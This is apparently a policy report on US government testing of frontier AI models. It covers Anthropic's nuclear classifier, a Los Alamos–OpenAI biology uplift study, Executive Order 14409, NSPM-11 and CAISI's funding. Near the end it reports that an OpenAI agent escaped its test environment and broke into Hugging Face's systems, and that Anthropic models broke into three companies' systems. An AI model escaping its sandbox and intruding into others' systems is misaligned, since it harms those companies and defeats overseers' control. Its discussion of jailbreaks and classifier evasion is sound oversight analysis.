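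The only correct detections that Anthropic describes were of prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying questions and did not know that the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red-teamers weren't writing for this classifier. But they also had no reason to disguise their questions from it, as a spy who had read the announcement might.

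Monitoring only part of the traffic also lowers the detection rate. Anthropic did not give the percentage it monitors, but if it checked a random 10% of conversations, for example, it would catch about 9.5% of the dangerous ones. A weapons project would probably take many conversations, though, and the chance of at least one flag over 20 of them would be about 86%, assuming independent checks.

### Sharing the method, and its critics

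Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. The forum now has a group on nuclear and radiological threats. According to the forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the group is developing a common understanding of the threats, tests and safeguards, and will publish material only after experts have reviewed it. That caution is reasonable, but it prevents the public from knowing how many companies use the method. No other company appears to have announced adopting the classifier.

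Some specialists doubted that the project had achieved much. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, told Wired in October 2025 that a chatbot is only as good as its training data. She argued that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a red team could find nothing even if its questions were not thorough. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists took the risk more seriously, but wanted Anthropic to explain its concerns in more detail.

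Khlaaf makes a good point about the models of 2024. It is weaker for later models that are much better at physics and engineering, since they may be able to work out some of what their training data leaves out. The red team's findings are secret, so it is hard for outsiders to settle the disagreement.

Stephenson's request is harder to answer. A terrorist group would need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely and a chatbot can't provide. A government with a weapons programme may have the material, but it also has its own physicists and could run a downloaded model that Anthropic doesn't monitor. The classifier would help most against someone between these cases, such as a small state programme that lacks expertise and uses Claude instead of a downloaded model. Anthropic has not said whether this is the user it has in mind.

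### OpenAI's biology experiment with Los Alamos

Biological weapons don't have the same bottleneck. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that organisms occur naturally and can reproduce, and that the equipment for working with them is common. They consider practical skill one of the main barriers for a beginner. A company can grade a chatbot's written instructions without government help, but testing whether beginners can follow them requires putting beginners in a laboratory.

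Los Alamos, which a contractor manages for the NNSA, began planning such an experiment with OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that experts and beginners would perform safe tasks as proxies for more dangerous ones, with help from GPT-4o, a model that could interpret images and speak. A user could point a camera at the bench and ask what had gone wrong. OpenAI's earlier tests had used written answers, and it noted that describing a procedure such as mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, is much easier than performing it.

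The published study was smaller than planned, with ten participants, all Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant had three days to insert a gene into *E. coli*, make the bacteria produce proinsulin (which the body turns into insulin), and prepare a sample for testing. Those who failed could try again.

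The first day's work was fairly easy for both groups. Most participants who failed did so on the second day, when they had to grow the bacteria to the right density before switching on the gene.

| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the first day, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Finished all three days, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
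| Laboratory test found proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The difference in first-attempt results, 60% against 20%, could easily be due to chance. If four of the ten people would have succeeded with either set of tools, random assignment would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. On the last measure, which comes closest to the purpose of the exercise, the groups differed by one person.

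Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift and acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance. Los Alamos National Laboratory was more confident five months before the paper was published, writing in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". Experts helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so the completion rates don't show what a beginner could do alone. This help may also have hidden part of ChatGPT's effect by letting people without ChatGPT finish when they would otherwise have failed.

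*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a larger randomised trial outside the Los Alamos partnership. Beginners attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to AI models gave a modest benefit but did not substantially raise the number who completed the tasks. This result is another reason not to conclude much from the three successes at Los Alamos. Neither experiment can show how much the models of late 2026 would help.

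#### What the observers noticed

The researchers learned more from watching the participants than from counting successes. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, but they found it distracting and mostly went back to the text. It also repeatedly gave them instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. These mistakes seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, though its long answers slowed people down.

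Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a safeguard could usefully focus on equipment. A chatbot might explain the biology but refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory machines. However, students need this kind of help, and a determined beginner could read the manuals that manufacturers publish. Developers might do better to treat such requests as a signal for monitoring than to refuse them all.

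They also recommend dividing a procedure into separate stages, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. At Los Alamos, a participant who failed on the second day did not go on to the third, so the researchers lost information about where ChatGPT might have helped. They also propose a rule of thumb for choosing the number of participants, based on how persistent an attacker would be. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with AI access should have about 100 people, so that researchers have a reasonable chance of seeing a success that happens only once in 100 tries.

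A study of that size could take months, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore suggest running a few large experiments, finding exactly where AI helps, and turning those findings into automatic tests for later models. The tests' reliability would depend on how closely the original experiments resemble the ways people use newer models, which would need checking from time to time.

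Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research fund. OpenAI provided access to its models, and two of its employees gave technical help. Los Alamos and OpenAI do not appear to have announced a larger version. The national laboratories also contribute to CAISI's work through the TRAINS Taskforce, but little of what they do there is public.

### The nuclear partnership after February 2026

In December 2025 Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership with the Department of Energy, mainly to use Claude in scientific research. Anthropic cited the nuclear classifier as an example of their earlier work together. Ten weeks later, it was uncertain whether the relationship would continue.

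On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that Claude was then available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson confirming that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

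Anthropic sued on 9 March and named the Energy Department among the defendants. The company cited its 2024 evaluation of a model with the department, done in a top secret environment, as evidence that the government had trusted it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes the rulings that followed. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order, and on 27 August the same judge permanently struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems. That decision does not prevent the NNSA from working with the company, because the NNSA is part of the Energy Department.

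It is unclear whether the NNSA has kept doing so. Neither the department nor Anthropic appears to have announced the outcome of the review. Other safeguard work with the government continued despite the dispute. CAISI kept a testing agreement with Anthropic, and in June the company worked with the government on the new classifier for Fable 5. The public accounts of that work don't mention the NNSA.

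Anthropic can run the nuclear classifier without the NNSA because it already has the indicators and the software, but updating the classifier alone would be much harder. The specialists based their list of indicators on tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, and a newer model may be able to help with steps that those models could not. Someone with access to the secrets would have to test the newer model to find out, and then decide what Anthropic's engineers may know about the results.

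## Classified assessment by the security agencies

In 2026 the government began to treat hacking by AI models somewhat as it treats nuclear weapons, as a danger that its own specialists should measure in secret. One reason was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could repair them. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the public release and shared a preview with 150 key players in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the flaws before criminals and foreign governments found them.

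On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which assigned security agencies to assess how well new models can hack. Three days later, in a memorandum called NSPM-11, he told defence and intelligence agencies to work with AI companies on security. CAISI kept its agreements with developers, but by 9 June officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

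The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending computer systems, starting with the government's own. In Section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of Defense (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to create the testing programme. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and, through the Commerce Department, the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

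The agencies first had to create a "classified benchmarking process" for hacking ability and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others. On a strict reading, the phrase refers only to the choice of threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean that the director also decides which models meet the threshold, and the order names nobody else who could decide this.

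The second task was to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. Suppose a company wants to release a new model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 15 March. It can first ask the government whether the model is covered. To answer, the government would probably need the NSA to run its secret tests on the model or an early version of it, and the order sets no time limit for this step.

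If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the banks and power companies get it, so the government's access can start on 30 January at the earliest. The company and the government choose these "trusted partners" together. The partners can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have it.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although Breaking Defense describes them as coming before publication. In the example, the government could have the model for 44 days before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that gave the testers one day would still be following the order.

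Section 3 ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House also said it was not overseeing all new models, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). A company can therefore refuse to take part, or take part and release its model whatever the testers find.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that companies can decline the testing but not the label. A company has no formal way to contest the NSA's decision, and the order creates no rights that a court could enforce. But the order attaches no duties to the label, and the NSA would normally need the company's help to test an unreleased model. The label would matter more if other officials relied on it, for example when deciding whether to impose export controls like those on Anthropic's models in June.

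### The abandoned May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with technology executives present. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

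Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full draft. The draft's section on testing is almost the same as the one Trump signed twelve days later, with the same classified benchmark, role for the NSA director and clause against licensing. The main difference is that the draft allowed up to 90 days of government access instead of 30. The signed version also names the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult, where the draft named only the director of NIST.

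Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. That is plausible for a company that already spends a month on its own final tests, since the government can test at the same time. But the 90 days were also a maximum, so the draft would not have required companies to wait that long. Sacks also argued that companies could become afraid to skip a long voluntary period, which may be a stronger argument.

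A shorter period also reduces the number of models the government has to test at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six were covered and each developer used the full period, the testers would have about six models at any time under the draft and about two under the signed order. The signed order would also give them only a third as long to find out what each model can do.

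### Which models the definition covers

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a chatbot that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen more dangerous would not be a covered frontier model if it couldn't break into even a badly protected computer. The order's arrangements for early access and trusted partners would not apply to it.

CAISI could still test this chatbot's abilities in biology if the developer had an agreement with it, and could call on experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. But the testers who found the danger would have no part in the new programme, and White House officials would decide whether they could publish anything about what they found.

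This gap may be small in practice for general-purpose chatbots. A model that is excellent at biology is usually good at programming too, so it may well pass a threshold for hacking, and the order does not then prevent the agencies from testing its knowledge of biology during the 30 days. The gap is wider for specialised models trained on DNA or protein sequences, which might help to design a pathogen but be unable to hack anything.

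Models with public weights are another gap. The order does not exempt them, but Defense One reports that the White House told developers in August that the testing programme would leave them out. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Cairncross spoke at a security conference the same day about making American open-source AI the world's preferred choice.

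| Model | Covered under the order's text? | Included in the August programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at hacking, private weights | Yes | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Strong at hacking, public weights | Yes | No |
| Strong at biology, weak at hacking | No | No |

Leaving out models with public weights is hard to justify on security grounds. Their developers can't withdraw them if someone finds a problem later, so testing them before release matters more. The administration may have worried that testing would slow the spread of American models while Chinese companies kept releasing theirs.

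The agencies can also change the threshold, since the order directs them to "maintain" the benchmark. If they kept it at the level of the first Mythos, nearly every leading model might soon exceed it, and the NSA would have many models to test. If they raised it as models improved, the programme would stop covering models as dangerous as those it first covered. Outsiders can't tell which the agencies have done, because the threshold is classified.

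### Joint security research under NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mainly aims to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, but it also calls for joint work with developers. Trump gave the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center.

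The partnerships are meant to protect American AI from attack. The memorandum lists malicious distillation as one danger, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train a copy. The agencies and companies may share intelligence about threats, run joint red-team exercises and do security research that companies could not carry out alone. The government may also help vet a company's staff and protect its data centres. All of these activities are optional.

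In a joint exercise, for example, NSA specialists might play foreign spies trying to steal a model's weights while the company's engineers try to detect them. The NSA and the company could then work together to fix any weaknesses they found, much as CAISI and OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. A company can hire people to attack its network, but they are unlikely to know how a particular foreign intelligence service works.

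Such an exercise would not test whether a chatbot helps a criminal who asks it for help, though the phrase "joint AI red-team exercises" is broad enough to include attacks on refusals and classifiers. Security against theft protects those safeguards indirectly, because a thief with the weights could remove them.

The memorandum also required the defense secretary (through the NSA director) and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security within the same 120 days. Cairncross and Kratsios, the president's science adviser, would review the methods before the agencies published any of them. Another clause calls for a plan that includes a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

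The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, such as the rule that no supplier may be able to switch off a system the military depends on. But the head of an agency can exempt testing arrangements for up to a year at a time, so the agency could keep testing a company's model after it stops buying the company's products.

NSPM-11 gives the NSA several roles but does not mention CAISI or the Commerce Department. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". He did not say which companies were cooperating or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean testing a model's security or using it for the agency's own work.

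The NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was already trying out a version of Mythos, using it to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA would therefore benefit from early access to a model while also deciding whether it is dangerous. Using the model may make the agency's specialists better judges of hacking ability, but it also gives them a reason not to share what they learn from it.

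### The halt to CAISI's publications

The order caused a dispute within the administration over who should test models. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Journal, names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and share its findings with other agencies.

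Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had played a large part in AI policy since Mythos appeared. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contributed to the president's AI programme. Lutnick had invited Cairncross that spring to help manage CAISI, so Cairncross was not simply the head of a rival office.

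OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the report. A company might prefer a tester it already knows to a new programme with secret standards, so its support doesn't necessarily mean that CAISI's tests were good.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supports a role for the NSA but asks that CAISI be free to continue its work and, where possible, publish it. He argues that published findings help researchers outside government. He also cites CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models had serious security weaknesses, as a warning to American businesses that might have used them.

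DeepSeek was a shrewd example for Budd to choose, because CAISI had published little about unreleased American models since 2024. A complete halt to publication would mainly have held back reports on Chinese models, which the administration itself wanted to publicise. Budd read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the text gives that decision to the agencies jointly.

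The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order. They finished the framework by August, but ABC News was still reporting in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI also had no permanent leader. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall had resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had taken over temporarily. The headline of Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026), published on 9 November, likewise described the centre as having no head and producing no reports.

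These descriptions are slightly too broad, because CAISI has published some work since the halt began. NIST released preliminary results on the Chinese model Kimi K3, including a comparison with GLM-5.2, whose weights came out a week after the Journal's report. On 24 November CAISI published its draft guidance on measuring uplift. But it does not appear to have published an assessment of a leading American model during the halt, and no official seems to have announced an end to the pause.

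### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). The official would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests measure hacking ability, but that the official gave no details of the scoring or of how the government would report results.

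The secrecy was more awkward because, days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three companies. A public account of the framework might have shown whether government testers would look for this kind of behaviour as well as hacking skill.

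Under the order, the framework should contain rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, protection against dishonest insiders and what the government may do with a model. The last of these matters because the NSA has its own interest in hacking. Without that rule, nobody outside the programme can tell whether, during the 30 days, the agency may only test an unreleased model or may also use it to look for weaknesses in foreign networks.

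Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the framework's details. Developers that the White House did not invite therefore could not tell whether the rules might one day apply to them. An article carried by the AI Now Institute adds that the leaked parts did not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

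Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* at the start of September that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) shows in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out almost everything of substance. The pages did reveal that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lawyer told Marcus that the group would keep pursuing the framework in court and expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing records.

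It is also unclear how much testing takes place under the framework. Kosiba's remarks at the end of August did not establish that companies had begun to supply models through it. The government had started reviewing models before the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The framework may have changed the rules for such reviews more than it changed how many take place.

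### American testers before British ones

In September 2026 the US government asked AI companies to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI did. That month Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, but it is uncertain whether it did so because of the request.

The request is consistent with the framework, under which the government gets a model before any other trusted partner. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, and the British government did not respond to its questions. If UK AISI qualified, it would have two weeks with the model in the example above, from 1 to 15 March; otherwise, it might have to wait for the public release.

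There is a reasonable argument for the American agencies to go first. If a model can find unknown flaws in American military networks, the NSA would want to repair them before anyone else, even an ally, learns about them. But the two governments' testers have often found more by working together, as they did with the Constitutional Classifiers. UK AISI has also published some of its own findings on American models, such as the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. While CAISI's reports are on hold, giving the British testers less time could also leave the public less informed.

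### Arguments for and against secrecy

This kind of testing requires some secrecy. A realistic hacking test may rely on software flaws that the NSA knows about and the manufacturer has not yet repaired, and publishing the test would reveal those flaws to criminals. Published questions could also end up in a later model's training data and distort its score. Foreign spies might use results for an unreleased model to decide which company's weights to steal first.

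Companies may also disclose more if they trust the government to keep the information private. The Congressional Research Service expects participating developers to face more probing questions about the design of their models, their training data and their red-teaming results. It also warns that gathering these details in federal systems creates a target for attackers. Withholding the information from the public therefore protects it only if the agencies can also keep foreign intelligence services out of those systems.

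These arguments are about test questions, results and technical details. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House official who spoke to Axios acknowledged that the material was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Disclosing how long the government may keep a model, or what it may use the model for, would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

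Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secret rules are particularly hard to defend when they are also voluntary, because customers and Congress can't complain if a company breaks a promise they don't know about. Only officials will know, and the order gives them no power to punish the company.

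Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, Deana El-Mallawany, warned that a process known only to powerful officials and companies invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. Nobody has produced evidence that officials have used the framework corruptly. But they have the opportunity, because the government helps choose which businesses get a model early, and a bank that can search its systems with a powerful new model weeks before its competitors has an advantage.

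Frazier and Rozenshtein had recognised this danger in the May draft. They wrote that a secret benchmark and a role in choosing trusted partners would let officials favour some companies over others, and that businesses left out might be less prepared for new attacks. They still supported the draft because they thought informal access, negotiated by officials case by case without stable rules, would be worse. Keeping the framework secret gives up part of the benefit of stable rules, because only the participating companies can rely on them and everyone else is still in much the same position as under informal access.

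### The proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It argues that mistakes could go unnoticed because no outside expert checks either decision. CAISI's records show that this can easily happen even with expert testers. One of its scoring programs counted a crashed server as proof that a model had exploited a particular flaw.

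Chance can also cause a model to be misclassified. Suppose models are covered if they solve at least half of 40 hacking tasks, and one model has a 55% chance of solving each task, independently of the others. That model would fall below the threshold about 20% of the time. With 400 tasks, this would happen about 2% of the time. An outside assessor could check whether the NSA uses enough tasks, and could run the test again when a score is close to the threshold.

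The federation proposes that the Department of Defense give this work to federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that do research for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and because their outside work is restricted, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

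These centres would be more independent of developers than the auditors that companies hire. But many of them get much of their income from the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. An assessor might hesitate to tell such an important customer that its benchmark was bad. Assessors chosen by Congress or a civilian agency would be freer to disagree, though they would also need security clearances and somewhere secure to work.

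The federation accepts that another organisation would add time and cost. If the assessor had to examine every model within the 30 days, the government's own testers would have less time. The assessor could avoid most of this by checking the benchmark once, before the NSA uses it, and then repeating the test for a few models each year.

The second part of the proposal would be easier to carry out. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help, in some cases through access to covered models. Public criteria would let a small water company check whether it qualifies and ask why a larger competitor got the model first.

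## Funding, staff and standing in law

American taxpayers fund CAISI, which had a budget of about $15 million in 2026, roughly a sixth of UK AISI's. Developers contribute access to their models and some of their engineers' time, but they do not seem to pay for the tests. No law specifically establishes CAISI. Commerce Secretary Lutnick changed its name and duties with an announcement, and a later secretary could probably close it the same way.

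### The $15 million of 2026

Most of the money comes from Congress's annual spending law for the Commerce Department. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. According to Federal Budget IQ, up to $10 million of this was for CAISI.

The rest comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created to help agencies replace old computer systems. In July 2024 the fund awarded $10 million to what was then the AI Safety Institute, as announced in GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank) and Transformer both describe the award as a loan spread over 2025 and 2026. If CAISI received half of it each year, its budget for 2026 was

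$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million.

Official documents roughly support this sum but do not confirm it. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives CAISI's base budget as $11 million, slightly above the ceiling that Congress set. It also shows a transfer of $4.3 million from the General Services Administration (GSA) for "IT modernization" in 2025, and none in 2026. NIST does not link the transfer to CAISI, but GSA runs the fund, so this may have been the first instalment. That would leave up to $5.7 million for 2026. CAISI's total could then be as low as $10 million, if none of that money arrived, or nearly $17 million, if all of it did.

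People also disagree about whether CAISI must repay the $10 million. GSA called it an investment, and Representative Haley Stevens called it a "one-time grant" in an email to FedScoop. Any repayment would come out of future budgets. Even if CAISI owes nothing, the award was due to run out in 2026, and without a replacement the centre would lose about a third of its funding.

Congress has not increased its own share of the funding since the institute was new. It provided up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024, before the institute had signed any testing agreements, and by May 2026 an appropriation of the same size had to support work with five developers. Stevens and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had unsuccessfully asked Congress for another $10 million before the fund made its award.

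More money might not have helped immediately. In 2025 NIST committed only $38 million of the $51 million Congress had provided for all its AI work, and planned to use the rest in 2026. The AI programme had 81 posts that year but only 67 full-time equivalent staff. NIST does not give separate figures for CAISI, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall was there, but slow hiring may have limited the centre as much as its budget did.

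### Staff and pay

NIST's budget does not show how many staff CAISI has. NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in 2026, and CAISI received about a fifth of the money for that work. IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs the government about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or outside contracts.

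Transformer reported in summer 2026 that many people considered CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. The staff included Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend. But the team is small and depends heavily on a few people, so the plan to move three senior officials to the White House could affect it more than a similar move would affect a large agency.

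CAISI also has to compete for staff with the companies whose models it tests. In its plans for 2027, NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 and $169,000 for AI researchers. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. IFP recommends using special hiring powers to pay senior specialists more than the normal civil service maximum, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

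### The request for 2027

The administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2027, $16 million more than its base of $11 million. NIST budget officials gave the total as $28 million in a June presentation, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), but they seem to have included an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, so $27 million is probably the better figure. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on the budget, also uses $27 million.

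CAISI's increase was the only one in the administration's request, which would cut NIST's total funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of the cut would come from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added. But the request would also reduce NIST's biotechnology programme by 35%, which could make it harder for CAISI to find biologists elsewhere in the agency.

NIST would use about $11 million of the increase for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That aim has little to do with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, so not all of the increase would go towards testing for them.

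The request includes 34 new posts, though NIST expected hiring delays to limit the first year's work to the equivalent of 25 full-time employees. The posts include two specialists in offensive hacking and many AI researchers, but none has biology in its title. Pay and benefits would account for less than a third of the $16 million, and much of the rest would go on research contracts, equipment and other services.

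In April 2026, NIST submitted a target of eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 if it got the increase, and four if it did not. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Unless they lift that restriction, CAISI could miss the target even if it receives all the money it asked for.

#### What Congress has done

Congress had not passed a full-year budget for NIST by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, close to the $729 million requested (Gates and Szakal's presentation). The Senate committee's bill would give NIST $1.1 billion in all (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related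 Agencies, 2027*). Neither figure shows how much CAISI would get.

Congress has passed a stopgap law funding the government until 11 December (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Under a stopgap, agencies can usually keep spending at the previous year's rate but cannot start new programmes. CAISI will therefore probably have to wait for a full-year law to fill the 34 posts.

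#### How much would be enough

IFP estimated how much money CAISI needs by pricing the tasks that the White House gave the centre in the AI Action Plan and those that Lutnick gave it in June 2025. IFP consulted organisations that evaluate AI and compared its staffing estimates with those of similar bodies, including UK AISI. It concluded that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million.

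The limited centre could test new models for the main dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, but would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or help industry respond to AI incidents. The larger centre could test more models more often and do all of the assigned work. Its most expensive task would be developing new tests and standards, at $24.6 million. Running tests and following developments in AI would cost $13.7 million. The total also covers management, computing and contracts.

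These estimates are rough, and IFP wants the government to spend more on CAISI. IFP assumes the same salary for everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Its estimates also cover every task on the White House's list, including some that are not safety testing, such as tracking the adoption of foreign AI. Even so, the $27 million request would pay for little more than IFP's limited centre. The administration prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models whose hacking abilities made testing more urgent.

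### Money from other agencies

CAISI's budget covers only part of what the government spends on testing. A Department of Energy scientist who helps the TRAINS Taskforce may stay on the department's payroll, and the NSA has its own specialists and computers. Los Alamos used its own research fund to pay for its biology experiment with OpenAI. Nobody appears to have published a total for this work, and the NSA's share would probably be classified.

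Executive Order 14409 gave agencies more work, which the Congressional Research Service notes they must do with existing funds. It adds that the Treasury did not specifically request money for 2027 to run the order's clearinghouse, which is supposed to collect information on AI-related software flaws. An agency that tests models under the order may therefore have to cut back on other work.

IFP also suggests that other agencies support CAISI directly by buying evaluations from it or lending it staff. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, could pay CAISI to find out whether a model could attack water systems. IFP considers such arrangements too small to support even its limited version of the centre. They could also lead CAISI to study whatever its customers want to know, even when another danger is more serious.

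The Commerce Department could avoid waiting for Congress by using more flexible money of its own. IFP estimates that NIST can move about 70% of its main research budget between priorities, and that a separate departmental fund for one-off costs usually has tens of millions of dollars a year. But NIST's other laboratories would object to losing money in a year when the administration already wanted to cut most of them.

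### What developers contribute

No developer appears to pay CAISI for testing. In the account that funds the centre, NIST's budget submission shows no income from outside the federal government in 2025 and none planned for 2026 or 2027. This does not rule out all payments to the agency, because NIST has a separate fund for work that others pay for. Companies in the NIST consortium, for instance, paid a $1,000 annual fee. But neither NIST nor any of the five developers seems to have announced a payment for evaluations.

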